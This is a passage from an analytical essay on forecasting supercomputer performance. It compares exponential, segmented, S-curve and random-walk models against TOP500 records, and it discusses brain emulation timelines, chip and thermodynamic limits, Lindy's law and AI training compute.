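Unlike a single S-curve, a stack requires the modeller to forecast waves that have not yet started. Even knowing the ceiling, midpoint and rate of every wave so far would not determine those of the next one. It could start next year or in twenty years, and it could raise the ceiling tenfold or a thousandfold. A modeller who uses a formula for regular waves is assuming when the next wave will start and how large it will be.

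M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, looked for warning signs in the market that might help forecast advances and found none. They studied 1.74 million electronic components listed by two distributors. For 29 measures of performance, such as the clock speed of memory chips, they tracked the level that only the best 1 percent of products reached. They counted an advance when this level improved by more than about 26 percent from one year of data to the next. Nearly 78 percent of the advances were over within a single year.

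They then tried to forecast the next advance for 204 such measures. One set of models used only the history of the best products. Another added twenty indicators of the range of products on sale, competition between manufacturers and changes in the market. The extra indicators did not improve the forecasts. This counts against the idea that a coming wave is visible in the products of the current one. But a component is much simpler than a supercomputer, so research budgets or laboratory prototypes might still give better signals.

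Supercomputer records also advance in jumps. Between the June lists of 1993 and 2008, five of the fifteen yearly changes account for 70 percent of the growth in the logarithm of speed, and the record did not change in three of those years.

Astral Codex Ten recommends Lindy's Law when a forecaster is truly ignorant about how long a process will last. The rule is that a process will, on average, continue for about as long as it already has. The answer depends on which process the forecaster picks. Record speeds have grown roughly exponentially for 33 years on the TOP500, which suggests that this growth will continue until 2059. Accelerated machines have held or contested the record for 18 years, which suggests 2044. The slower growth that began in 2013 would last until 2039. The rule doesn't predict how fast the next wave will grow.

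### A forecast from 2008

June 2008 is a good starting point for a hindcast. The TOP500 was exactly fifteen years old, and Roadrunner had just become the first machine above one petaFLOP/s, at 1.026. The record had risen 17,200-fold from the CM-5's 59.7 gigaFLOP/s, which is 14.07 doublings, or one every 1.07 years. At that rate, the record would double another 16.9 times over the next eighteen years and reach 124 exaFLOP/s in June 2026. The actual record, LineShine's 2.198 exaFLOP/s, is lower by a factor of 56.

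The error did not build up steadily, as the forecasts for individual machines show.

| Date | Machine | Forecast, petaFLOP/s | Actual, petaFLOP/s | Forecast ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2012 | Titan | 17.9 | 17.6 | 1.0 |
| Jun 2013 | Tianhe-2 | 26.5 | 33.9 | 0.8 |
| Jun 2016 | Sunway TaihuLight | 186 | 93 | 2.0 |
| Jun 2018 | Summit | 683 | 122 | 5.6 |
| Jun 2020 | Fugaku | 2,510 | 416 | 6.0 |
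| Jun 2022 | Frontier | 9,200 | 1,102 | 8.4 |
| Nov 2024 | El Capitan | 43,800 | 1,742 | 25 |
| Jun 2026 | LineShine | 124,000 | 2,198 | 56 |

The forecast was accurate for five years, up to 2013, but not for the next thirteen. It was almost exactly right for Titan and slightly too low for Tianhe-2, so anyone who checked it in 2013 would have concluded that it worked. The trend then changed, mainly because of power limits and slower progress in chips.

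A stack of S-curves would have forecast too little or too much, depending on what the modeller assumed about new technologies. If the modeller assumed no further wave, the total would have levelled off near 2008 speeds. A ceiling at Roadrunner's own speed is too low by a factor of about 2,100, and a ceiling at twice that speed, which early fits tend towards, is too low by a factor of about 1,100. If the modeller assumed that new waves would keep arriving regularly, the stack would have continued the old average growth and given roughly the same 124 exaFLOP/s as the exponential. The two forecasts differ by a factor of at least 60,000, and the fit to past data gives no reason to prefer either.

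A stack of S-curves could have given the right answer only if the modeller had assumed new waves would arrive less often or raise the ceiling less, and nothing in the records up to 2008 indicated either.

### What the experts expected

In 2008, DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, asked a group of specialists whether an exascale machine was possible by 2015. According to ORNL, the US laboratory that later housed Frontier, the specialists agreed that it was not, unless the technology changed direction.

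*Frontier vs the Exascale Report* (Kogge and Dally, 2022) revisited that study after Frontier had reached the goal seven years past DARPA's target date. The study had also sketched a machine for 2015 that would deliver 14.9 gigaFLOP/s per watt but draw 67 MW, more than three times the permitted 20 MW. Summit achieved 14.7 gigaFLOP/s per watt in 2018, and a version 6.7 times as large would have run at about one exaFLOP/s on the same 67 MW.

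The specialists' efficiency forecast was therefore about three years too early, but they correctly identified power as the main obstacle. They also correctly expected chips with many simple cores, flat clock speeds and memory stacked in layers. Kogge and Dally list designs that mix different kinds of processor among the things the study missed. Roadrunner, the fastest machine at the time, already used such a design and was the first machine of the accelerator wave, but the specialists did not foresee how far that wave would go.

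A commentator did better in insideHPC's *The Exascale Timeframe* (2012), moving the expected date of the first exascale machine from 2018 to 2022. Frontier arrived in 2022 with 1.1 exaFLOP/s (Kothe, 2023, *Exascale Reflections*). The records showed no sign of a delay when the commentator wrote, since Sequoia had just come in slightly above the old trend. The commentator considered the cost, the years of research still needed and the lack of clear leadership. This supports the advice to look outside the series, although one correct guess among many forecasts is weak evidence.

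### Error bands for the 2008 forecast

A forecast should also come with a range, and we need to know how wide it was to judge the 2008 hindcast fairly. The usual method fits a straight line to the logarithm of speed and takes the scatter around the line as the error. For the ten record machines up to Roadrunner, this fit has speed doubling every 1.08 years and gives 91 exaFLOP/s for June 2026, with a 95 percent range of 12 to 690 exaFLOP/s. The actual record is far below that range.

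The line's range is too narrow because the method treats every deviation as temporary. After a bad decade, the line still expects the record to return to the old path. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, use a random walk with drift instead:

ln y(t) = ln y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ, the drift, is the average yearly growth, and n(t) is that year's random shock. Shocks accumulate, so a forecast starts from the latest record. If K is the standard deviation of the shocks, m the number of yearly changes used to estimate the drift and τ the number of years ahead, the variance of the forecast error is about

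K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The term τ comes from future shocks. The term τ²/m arises because the forecaster does not know the true drift, and it is the larger of the two once τ exceeds m.

The June lists from 1993 to 2008 give fifteen yearly changes, with a drift of 0.65 and a K of 0.59. For a forecast eighteen years ahead, the standard error is 0.59 × √(18 + 18²/15), or 3.7 in natural logarithms. Allowing for uncertainty in K itself, the 95 percent range runs from 41 petaFLOP/s to about 380 zettaFLOP/s (a zettaFLOP/s is 10^21 operations per second), a factor of about 3,000 either side of 124 exaFLOP/s. LineShine is well inside this range. Under the model, the chance of a record that low or lower was about 15 percent.

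This range is nearly useless for planning, and it is probably wider than it should be. Because records come in jumps, a small rise tends to follow a large one. The correlation between one year's change and the next is −0.26, so the shocks partly cancel. Farmer and Lafond have a second formula that allows for such correlation, and it narrows the range to a factor of about 330 either way, which still includes LineShine. However, fifteen changes are too few to measure the correlation well, and it was mostly positive among the technologies that Farmer and Lafond studied. A positive correlation would widen the range.

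"How Predictable Is Technological Progress?" tested a random walk with drift on the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. From every possible past date, it estimated the drift from the previous five yearly changes and forecast costs up to twenty years ahead, producing 6,391 forecasts. The errors grew with the horizon much as the model predicts, but the mean squared error was about twice what independent shocks would produce. Allowing for positive correlation between shocks removed the difference. The random walk was also more accurate on average than a straight-line trend, especially over short periods.

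Over long horizons, technologies tended to improve slightly more slowly than forecast, as supercomputers did after 2008. For horizons up to eleven years, this could have been chance. Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. Farmer and Lafond's fits to this pattern imply a K of about 0.4 to 0.5 for a drift of 0.65, so the supercomputer record is somewhat more erratic than expected for its rate of improvement.

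### A break in the trend

The segmented exponential explains the miss most simply, as a change in the growth rate. Jonathan Koomey, who studies the energy use of computers, and Samuel Naffziger of AMD were among those who measured that change, in a 2019 study that AMD commissioned. Koomey explains in *Our analysis of supercomputer efficiency over time* that they dated each machine by the year it started operating and split the series at 2009. The Next Platform's *The Supercomputing Efficiency Curve Bends In The Right Direction* reports that the top machine's performance doubled every 0.97 years from 2002 to 2009 and every 2.34 years afterwards. A single trend line through the whole period, with the planned Frontier as its last point, gives a doubling time of 1.35 years.

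These rates allow a second hindcast. In June 2019, Summit held the record with 148.6 petaFLOP/s. The table projects that speed forward at each of these rates and at the average rate of the record series from 1993 to 2019.

| Rate | Doubling time, years | June 2022, exaFLOP/s | June 2026, exaFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the 2009 break | 2.34 | 0.36 | 1.2 |
| Single line from 2002 | 1.35 | 0.69 | 5.4 |
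| Record series since 1993 | 1.22 | 0.81 | 7.8 |
| Actual record | – | 1.10 | 2.2 |

In 2022 the segmented model was the least accurate, with Frontier three times as fast as it predicted, and the long-run average since 1993 came closest. By 2026 the order had reversed. The segmented forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9, the single line was too high by a factor of 2.5, and the long-run average was too high by a factor of 3.6. The single line had an unfair advantage because its rate included Frontier's planned speed.

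Koomey had noted that Frontier would be well above the trend and that machines after 2009 scattered much more than those before. AMD, which makes Frontier's chips, had an interest in that comparison, but the later record confirms it. It is also hard to date a break. Koomey and Naffziger chose 2009, Kogge and Dally chose 2013, and the hindcast from 2008 supports the later date.

More fundamentally, the segmented model cannot predict a break and can only describe one after it happens. In 2008 it would have given the same forecast as the plain exponential, or a higher one if the modeller had started the last segment in 2002.

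### Faster than exponential

Longer series can instead show accelerating growth. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) examines storage density, bandwidth and calculation speed, and the cost of each. Five of the six series go back to the nineteenth century, and all consist only of record values. In every series, the doubling time had shortened, and the authors could reject a constant growth rate.

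They tried three curves whose growth rate changes over time. The first is a hyperbola, whose doubling time falls linearly to zero, at which point the curve becomes infinite. The second is the double exponential favoured by Kurzweil, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. The third is an exponential with one break. On the BIC, the exponential with a break scored better than the hyperbola for five of the six measures, and the double exponential scored worse than the hyperbola for four. But the differences were too small to choose between the curves, although they diverge wildly when extended.

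Supercomputers followed this pattern until 2008. Speed doubled every 2.0 years from the CDC 6600 to the CM-5 and every 1.07 years from the CM-5 to Roadrunner. A hyperbola through those three machines becomes infinite in about 2025. A double exponential through them gives about 270 zettaFLOP/s for June 2026, about 120,000 times the actual record. Both curves fit the 44 years up to 2008 better than an exponential does but forecast the next 18 years far worse.

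Nagy and colleagues did not recommend this. They point out that a hyperbola must eventually break down, because infinite performance is impossible, and that their data were much too uncertain to show when. They also warn that fits to past data are unreliable guides to the future, even after a penalty for extra parameters. They ask how a forecaster who allows a break between two trends can know that there won't be a third, an objection that applies more strongly to a stack of S-curves.

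### Comparing the models fairly

Adding parameters usually lowers the sum of squared errors. The AIC and BIC penalize extra parameters, but not choices that the modeller made after looking at the data, such as Koomey and Naffziger's break in 2009 and the four groups of supercomputers. Both criteria also assess a curve's fit only to past data, and the hyperbola shows that a curve can fit past data well and still predict poorly.

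A hindcast is fairer if the modeller makes every choice again using only the information available at the time. A hindcast from 2008, for example, should not include an accelerator wave whose ceiling was learned in 2026. In 2008, a modeller could not have honestly fitted a stack with one wave per technology, because Roadrunner was the only accelerated machine. They would have had to guess the accelerator wave or leave it out.

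A fair test also gives the competing models the same data, starting dates and horizons. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) meets these conditions. It compares Moore's law, under which costs fall steadily over time, with Wright's law, under which they fall as total production grows. Both models forecast the same technologies from the same five yearly changes. In the great majority of cases, their errors had the same sign and a similar size. Such a test may therefore find no winner, because the same unexpected changes cause errors in both forecasts.

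Testing forecasts from one starting date at one horizon is not enough to choose between methods. The forecasts from 2008 can be scored by the probability each gave to speeds close to the actual one, which penalises ranges that are too narrow or too wide. For Tianhe-2 in 2013, the straight line gave about twice as much probability as the random walk. For LineShine in 2026, the random walk gave about 26 times as much as the straight line. A forecaster who cares about the next five years might reasonably choose a different method from one who cares about the next twenty.

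The supercomputer record is too short to test the fit well by itself. Using fifteen years of data for the fit leaves room for only one eighteen-year forecast in the period since 1993, and most of the same unexpected changes affect forecasts from neighbouring years. Farmer and Lafond addressed this problem by pooling many technologies and by simulating the overlapping forecasts to estimate how much their errors would vary by chance.

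A modeller could test stacked S-curves in the same way by first fixing a rule for future waves, such as equal spacing and a constant ratio between ceilings. Over long horizons, that rule gives the same growth as an exponential, so the stack can differ only by predicting which years will be faster or slower. For waves with a ceiling ratio of 1,000, a spacing of ten years and a k of 1.0, the stack deviates from the exponential by a factor of about 1.4 in either direction. This is no larger than the typical scatter of the record machines, and the TOP500 has so far covered only about three such waves.

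## Forecasting future supercomputers

A forecast of the record in June 2036 can start from LineShine's 2.198 exaFLOP/s. If speed doubles every D years, the record after ten years will be

2.198 exaFLOP/s × 2^(10/D)

The answer depends on which past period is used to estimate D. The table gives three choices, plus a case in which the present wave levels off and no new one follows. The ceiling of 3 exaFLOP/s in that case comes from the logistic curve for the accelerated machines, with Roadrunner and LineShine included. The last two columns show how much electricity each machine would need, first at LineShine's efficiency and then if efficiency goes back to doubling every two years, as it did from 2008 to 2022.

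| Assumption | Doubling time, years | Record in 2036, exaFLOP/s | Power at LineShine's efficiency | Power if efficiency doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth as in 1993–2026 | 1.3 | 431 | 8.3 GW | 260 MW |
| Growth as in 2013–2026 | 2.2 | 54 | 1.0 GW | 33 MW |
| Growth as in 2022–2026 | 4.0 | 12 | 240 MW | 7 MW |
| Present wave levels off, no successor | – | 3 | 58 MW | 2 MW |

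The first row is hard to believe without a new technology, because 8.3 GW is about 200 times what LineShine draws. The second row depends on how efficient chips become. A machine of 54 exaFLOP/s would need less power than LineShine if efficiency improves at its old pace, but a gigawatt if efficiency stays where it has been since 2022.

Small choices also change the forecast. The second row measures growth from Tianhe-2, which was unusually fast for its time. Starting instead from Titan, which is seven months older, raises the forecast from 54 to 77 exaFLOP/s. The segmented exponential, which uses every machine since 2013 and doubles every 1.9 years, gives 84 exaFLOP/s.

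The random walk with drift gives a much wider range. The 33 yearly changes in the June lists from 1993 to 2026 have a mean and a standard deviation of 0.53 each, in natural logarithms. For 2036, the 95 percent range runs from 9 exaFLOP/s to 21 zettaFLOP/s, centred on 431 exaFLOP/s. A record of 3 exaFLOP/s would fall below this range. Under the random walk, a long stall is very unlikely because the record has never stalled for ten years, but a stack of S-curves allows one whenever the next technology is late.

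### A new wave of unknown date and size

Suppose that the present wave stops at 3 exaFLOP/s and that a new technology reaches the same speed n years before June 2036. It roughly doubles in speed every year at first, as vector machines did, and levels off at r times the old ceiling. Its speed in 2036, in exaFLOP/s, is

y = 3r / (1 + (r − 1) × 2^(−n))

The record is whichever technology is faster.

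| New technology takes the record in | r = 10 | r = 100 | r = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 29 | 216 | 612 |
| June 2032 | 19 | 42 | 47 |
| June 2036 or later | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The date a new technology takes over matters more than the height of its ceiling, unless it takes over soon. A technology that takes over in 2032 has only four years to grow by 2036, so a ceiling 1,000 times the old one gives almost the same record that year as a ceiling 100 times the old one.

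To turn the table into a forecast, the modeller must assign a probability to each date and size. Suppose the takeover is equally likely at any time in the twenty years from June 2026, and r is uniformly distributed on a logarithmic scale from 10 to 1,000. The record in 2036 is then still 3 exaFLOP/s in half of the possible futures, above 54 exaFLOP/s in about 23 percent, and above 431 exaFLOP/s in about 4 percent.

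If the modeller expects the next technology to take over within ten years rather than twenty, the median rises from 3 to about 46 exaFLOP/s. The record series gives no reason to prefer ten years to twenty, so the median reflects the modeller's opinion about when that technology will arrive.

### Sandberg's forecast of brain emulation

The clearest case of a curve determining a forecast concerns whole brain emulation, the hypothetical technology of scanning a brain in detail and running a working model of it on a computer. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) estimated when it might arrive by generating 100,000 random futures.

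Each future needs enough computing power, a project that can pay for it, a way to scan a whole brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a model. Sandberg drew each ingredient at random:

- The level of detail that an emulation needs, centred on the detailed electrical behaviour of neurons. This sets the computing power required.
- A budget between $1 million and $1 billion, with equal chances on a logarithmic scale.
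- A start date for serious scanning research within the next 30 years. Scanning then takes about ten years, give or take ten, and the neuroscience has a much wider spread of 30 years.
- A future path for computing power per dollar.

To forecast computer performance, Sandberg resampled a historical data set by Koh and Magee and fitted an S-curve to each sample. In his model, brain emulation arrives in the year when the hardware, scanning and neuroscience are all ready.

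The samples come from the same history, but their ceilings differ enormously because data from before the midpoint barely constrain the ceiling. For 2100, the median is 7.7 × 10^20 MIPS (million instructions per second) per dollar, and the 90 percent range spans 37 orders of magnitude, from 1.3 × 10^9 to 3.0 × 10^46.

Sandberg also ran the model on an older data set by the economist William Nordhaus, and then with exponentials in place of S-curves.

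| Hardware model | Median arrival | Middle half of arrivals | Runs in which hardware never suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-curves, Koh and Magee's data | 2064 | 2053–2080 | 20% |
| S-curves, Nordhaus's data | 2059 | 2047–2074 | 51% |
| Exponentials | 2115 | 2101–2129 | None |

The exponential gives the latest date, even though it has no ceiling, because it averages over the whole history and so misses the faster growth after 2000. The S-curves follow that faster growth and continue it for some decades before they flatten. For supercomputers, recent growth has been slower than the average, so a single exponential raises the forecast instead.

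The interquartile ranges in the first and last rows do not overlap. Someone who saw only the S-curve results would have thought 2053 to 2080 fairly represented the uncertainty, but changing the curve moves the median by 51 years.

The medians also exclude runs that never succeed. With Koh and Magee's data, only 40 percent of all runs have succeeded by 2064. Nordhaus's data give an earlier median but a more pessimistic forecast, with about a quarter of all runs succeeding by 2059 and most never succeeding.

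### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson, who had encouraged Sandberg to build the model, objected to its ceiling on computing power per dollar, which implies that the cost of computing soon reaches a floor. In the results Hanson saw, costs approached that floor by about 2040. He could accept physical limits and slower progress, but not a permanent halt while artificial computing still cost far more than a biological brain. He also pointed out that the money available to a project never grows in the model, which amounts to assuming that economic growth stops.

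Hanson read an earlier version, which used Nordhaus's data and had the median of 2059. He complained that it left out how often emulation never arrives. Version 1.2 puts this at 51 percent and makes Koh and Magee's data the main case. It also adds the exponential fits, where Sandberg grants that physical limits need not imply a minimum cost per operation, since a rich enough civilisation could afford vast resources.

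Hanson seems right about the floor. Physics limits operations per joule or per kilogram, but the price of a joule or a kilogram can keep falling relative to income. Replacing the S-curve with an exponential removes the floor, but the exponential does not reflect the recent growth rate. An exponential with breaks could follow that rate, but Sandberg objects that a modeller can get almost any growth rate by putting a break near or after the end of the data.

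Hardware may not have been the main obstacle to brain emulation, although in Sandberg's main case it is the last requirement to be met in 56 percent of runs, compared with 35 percent for neuroscience. Dongarra describes a simulation on LineShine with 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has, and 100 trillion synapses. It ran at 24.4 petaFLOP/s, about 1 percent of the peak speed of the nodes it used. But the simulated network is simplified and built from general medical and physiological knowledge, whereas an emulation would have to reproduce one particular brain.

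### A ceiling from the size of atoms

Engineers can estimate a ceiling on performance from the properties of chips instead of from the bend in its growth curve. In Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu did this using data on 1,948 GPU models released between 2006 and 2021.

They first related a GPU's speed to its number of cores and its process size, the figure in nanometres that manufacturers use to label each generation of chips:

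speed ≈ 10^10.07 × cores^0.92 × (process size)^(−0.40)

Doubling the number of cores raises speed by 89 percent, and halving the process size raises it by 32 percent. The two variables explain 95 percent of the variation in the logarithm of speed. The number of cores had been doubling every 2.7 years and process size halving every 4.8 years.

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu extended these trends up to two limits. The first is transistor size, which stops shrinking between 0.7 nanometres, close to the size of a silicon atom, and about 3 nanometres. After that, designers can add cores only by using fewer transistors in each one. The second limit is the minimum number of transistors per core. No GPU in the data had fewer than 600,000, so the minimum lies near that figure or somewhat above it.

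In a thousand random draws, the median dates for the two limits were 2030 and 2033. The fastest simulated GPUs stopped improving between 2027 and 2035, at 100 to 1,000 teraFLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic. That range excludes tensor cores, the matrix units that do most AI work. The model also excludes chips with stacked layers of transistors and any technology other than today's transistors.

The ceiling depends on the extrapolated trends as well as on the size of atoms. The method gives a ceiling of 300 to 5,000 teraFLOP/s when applied to typical GPUs instead of the fastest ones, so typical GPUs would end up faster than the best. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu attribute this to the steeper trend of typical GPUs and trust the lower figure more. Extrapolating process size to the scale of atoms is also doubtful because process size no longer measures any part of the transistor, although they found that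 it still closely tracks the transistor's smallest dimension.

Newer chips have already entered the range. AMD's MI300A, the chip in El Capitan, has a peak of 122.6 teraFLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic without its matrix units. AMD reached that peak partly by stacking dies (separate pieces of silicon), which the model leaves out. LineShine's LX2 reaches 120.6 teraFLOP/s, according to Dongarra, but only with matrix units. At lower precision, chips can far exceed the range. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) gives Nvidia's Rubin accelerator a peak of about 50 petaFLOP/s in 4-bit arithmetic, 50 times the top of the range. That peak assumes the chip can skip many multiplications by zero.

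Supercomputers can keep getting faster after individual chips reach a performance limit, because builders can add more chips if they have enough money and electricity. Suppose a chip reaches 1,000 teraFLOP/s at 32 bits and, like the LX2, half that at 64 bits. A machine with as many of these chips as LineShine has processors, and the same efficiency on HPL, would run at about 18 exaFLOP/s. To reach 54 exaFLOP/s, it would need three times as many chips, about 136,000.

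Other estimates allow for more improvement in chips. Epoch AI cites the 2022 edition of the chip industry's roadmap, the IRDS, which projected that the shrinking of chip features would level off around 2028. It also cites a 2021 analysis by a writer known as Veedrac, who thought that transistor density could still rise 20- to 100-fold, depending on whether stacking works. Density gains within Veedrac's range could provide the 25-fold increase in speed needed to reach the forecast 54 exaFLOP/s, but only if the power per transistor fell almost as fast as density rose.

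### Amdahl's law at the exascale

The most pessimistic forecast was for the machine as a whole. In *Finally, how many efficiencies the supercomputers have?*, Végh (2020) concluded that supercomputers had reached their technical limits and that their development was "out of steam". Liao and colleagues in China had expected in 2018 that zettascale computing would arrive in little more than a decade, but Végh argued that such extrapolations ignore the time processors spend waiting for one another.

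Végh used Amdahl's law, under which the serial share of a job limits the speedup from extra processors. He considered steps that cannot happen in parallel. A signal takes about a microsecond to cross a machine with 100-metre cables and return. The core that coordinates a job has to address the others one at a time, which takes millions of clock cycles on the largest machines unless the builders group the cores. An operating system takes about 20,000 cycles to start and stop a task. He estimated from such figures that the serial share could hardly fall below 1 part in 10 or 20 million.

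This coordinating work also grows with the number of cores. Végh argued that adding cores beyond a certain number makes the machine slower. He put this limit at about ten million cores for HPL and expected measured performance to break down as machines approached one exaFLOP/s. In a version of the paper with data up to November 2021, he discussed Frontier and Aurora, the two planned American exascale machines, and reported no sign that either was running.

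Frontier passed one exaFLOP/s seven months later. By June 2026, TOP500 listed five machines at or above that speed, including Aurora. El Capitan has 11.3 million cores and LineShine has 13.8 million, both above Végh's maximum. LineShine reaches 80 percent of its peak speed. Végh's method gives it a serial share of 1 part in 56 million, well below the minimum he estimated.

One reason is the size of the benchmark problem. Dongarra reports that LineShine solved a system of 37.6 million equations. At its measured speed, that takes about four and a half hours, so starting and stopping the job takes up very little of the run. Végh knew that long runs reduce the serial share. He treated Fugaku and TaihuLight as partial exceptions to his rule because some of their cores specialise in coordination, but they turned out to be a better guide to later machines than the rule was.

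Supercomputers can become faster despite the limit on cores if each core does more work. Germany's JUPITER Booster reaches exactly one exaFLOP/s this way, with 4.8 million cores.

Végh's formula can still give a conditional ceiling. If builders added cores to an existing design and the serial share stayed the same, speed would approach

ceiling = Rmax / (1 − Rmax/Rpeak)

| Machine | Rmax ÷ Rpeak | Ceiling, exaFLOP/s | First record above the ceiling |
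|---|---|---|---|
| Sunway TaihuLight | 74% | 0.36 | Fugaku, June 2020 |
| Summit | 74% | 0.57 | Frontier, June 2022 |
| Fugaku | 82% | 2.5 | None yet |
| Frontier | 66% | 4.0 | None yet |
| El Capitan | 64% | 5.0 | None yet |
| LineShine | 80% | 11 | None yet |

Each new design has raised the performance ceiling, which rose 31-fold in the ten years from TaihuLight to LineShine. Applied to one design, Amdahl's law shows how far that design can be scaled up without other improvements. It is little help in forecasting 2036, because nobody would build a 54 exaFLOP/s machine by making LineShine 25 times larger. The formula also attributes all lost performance to serial work, even when the loss comes from cores waiting for memory.

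Végh's argument holds up better on work that requires more communication. The HPCG benchmark solves sparse systems of equations, in which most coefficients are zero, and processors have to exchange data at every step. Fugaku ran it at about 13 petaFLOP/s in 2020, and LineShine now leads with 22, a 1.7-fold gain in six years, compared with a fivefold gain on HPL. Most of the difference probably comes from slow memory rather than Amdahl's law, but many scientific programs behave more like HPCG than like HPL. A forecast of 54 exaFLOP/s on HPL therefore doesn't imply that scientific programs will run 25 times as fast.

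Végh wrote that both ordinary supercomputers and SpiNNaker, a machine built for brain simulation, could in practice simulate only about 80,000 neurons, because all the neurons must exchange results at every time step. The later LineShine simulation has about a million times as many. Dongarra does not report how its speed compares with a living brain's, so it may not meet the real-time standard that SpiNNaker's designers had set.

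### The Landauer limit

The firmest ceiling comes from thermodynamics. In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least

E = k_B × T × ln 2

of heat, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, this is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules, so one joule can pay for at most 3.5 × 10^20 erasures.

Sharma compares Landauer's limit with El Capitan's 5.9 × 10^10 floating-point operations per joule. The limit is about six billion times higher, but it is measured in bit erasures per joule, and one floating-point operation changes many bits. If each operation erased 10,000 bits, the gap would shrink to a factor of about 600,000, or 19 doublings. At the old pace of one doubling every two years, machines would reach the limit in the early 2060s.

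On the same assumption, a 431 exaFLOP/s machine at the Landauer limit would run on about 12 kilowatts, so the limit rules out none of the forecasts for 2036. The efficiency of the record machines has stalled since 2022 while still far below the limit, so the present obstacle is engineering. AI chips are also drawing more power. Sharma puts Nvidia's accelerators at about 1 kilowatt in the Blackwell generation and 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts in the next generation, Rubin.

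The Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, matters more over the long run. Sandberg also fitted S-curves to energy efficiency, and after 2050 his scenarios increasingly approach or exceed the limit. Progress would then slow unless designers turned to reversible computing, which avoids erasing information. Cooling would not help much, because going from 300 to 3 kelvin lowers the minimum energy only 100-fold and refrigeration itself uses energy.

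### What could start the next wave

The next few years are somewhat less uncertain than the curves suggest, because record machines take years to build. LineShine's designers began developing its hardware in 2023, according to Dongarra, and it took the record three years later. Any machine that takes the record before about 2029 is probably already in development.

The publicly announced candidates belong to the present S-curve because they combine CPUs with GPUs. In 2025 Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which runs Frontier, announced a successor named Discovery for delivery in 2028, and Japan's RIKEN institute announced FugakuNEXT for about 2030. If either sets a record, forecasters will learn whether efficiency has started to improve again.

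Public announcements are incomplete, though. LineShine debuted on the TOP500 list in first place. TOP500 (2026) notes that China reported no further big systems for the November list.

Dongarra sees LineShine's design, with matrix units inside the CPU, as a new direction for supercomputers. The design would count as the start of a wave only if its successors outperformed GPU machines at equal power.

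Stacking transistors in layers is the nearest candidate for the next S-curve, since manufacturers already stack memory and whole dies. It fits more transistors on a chip without making them smaller, but it produces more heat in the same area. A machine already limited by electricity would gain mainly because data would travel shorter distances.

More distant candidates include optical, analog, neuromorphic (brain-like) and quantum computers. Epoch AI gives two reasons not to expect any of them to take over just as transistors stop shrinking. Decades of investment have gone into today's chips, so even a better alternative would need a lot of time and money to catch up. Some also depend on small components and would meet the same size limits.

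Analog, optical and quantum computers could transform some kinds of computing without raising the TOP500 record, because HPL requires 64-bit arithmetic and a prescribed method of solving equations. Analog and optical machines usually compute at low precision, and quantum computers get their advantage from using different methods.

### Assuming that a trend will last as long again

When forecasters can't predict from engineering when a trend will end, they can use Lindy's Law and assume that it will last about as long again as it already has. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argued for this in 2026.

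His examples are forecasts of plateaus that didn't arrive when expected. United Nations demographers kept expecting falling birth rates to level off in countries where they went on falling. The *World Energy Outlook* made the same mistake about the growth of solar power. Both trends had to level off eventually, but the forecasters had no good reason to expect it right away.

The rule follows from assuming that we observe a trend at a random point in its life. Suppose it has lasted a years. It will last at least x more years only if we are now no further than a/(a + x) of the way through. If every point is equally likely, then

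chance of lasting at least x more years = a / (a + x)

A trend of age a has a one-half chance of lasting another a years, so its median remaining life is its current age. Alexander calls this an average, but under this formula the average is infinite, because very long lives remain fairly likely. He dates the current period of AI progress to 2019, which makes it seven years old. The chance that it ends within two years is then 1 − 7/9, or 22 percent.

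The slower growth in record supercomputer performance that began in 2013 has lasted thirteen years. The rule gives it a 57 percent chance of lasting until 2036, which would put the record near 54 exaFLOP/s. There is a 43 percent chance that the growth rate changes before then, but the rule does not predict whether it would rise or fall.

A forecaster could have used the same rule in 2008, when the TOP500 record had been growing quickly for fifteen years. It would have given that growth a 75 percent chance of lasting five more years and a 45 percent chance of lasting until 2026; the growth lasted the five years but not until 2026. These odds are sensible, and much less confident than a forecast that extended the exponential. But the fifteen years were counted from the first list rather than from a change in technology, so the age used in the formula depended partly on when record-keeping began.

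A more basic objection from critics of the essay was that the rule suits things without a natural lifespan, such as books, which may stay in print longer the longer they have already lasted. It fails for people, since someone who has lived 100 years will not live 100 more. To know whether the rule applies to a trend, we need to know whether the trend is approaching a limit, which is what we wanted to find out.

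Another criticism is that people do not notice trends at random moments. A trend attracts the most attention after it has run for a long time and produced spectacular results, so most observers may notice it near its end. The rule would then overestimate how much longer the trend will last.

Alexander would presumably reply to both that he offers the rule only for cases of real ignorance. He says that the best forecast comes from understanding the process, as when an engineer works out the top speed of a ramjet. We are not completely ignorant about supercomputers, since we know roughly how much power the largest sites can supply, how efficient current chips are and which machines are under construction. This knowledge is a better guide than the age of the trend for the next three or four years, but it doesn't extend to 2036, because nobody has yet designed the chips.

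## Forecasting AI training compute

The compute that developers use to train their largest language models has grown about fivefold every year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The TOP500 record took six years to grow that much, from Fugaku to LineShine. Training compute is the total number of operations in a training run, measured in FLOP, so it depends on the run's length as well as the machine's speed.

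### Why the TOP500 record is a poor guide to AI

HPL tests 64-bit arithmetic, but developers train AI models mostly at 16 or 8 bits. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) illustrate the difference with Microsoft's Eagle and Japan's Fugaku, which have similar HPL scores of 561 and 442 petaFLOP/s. At 8 bits, Eagle's peak speed is nearly seven times Fugaku's, because its GPUs have matrix units for low precision and Fugaku's processors do not.

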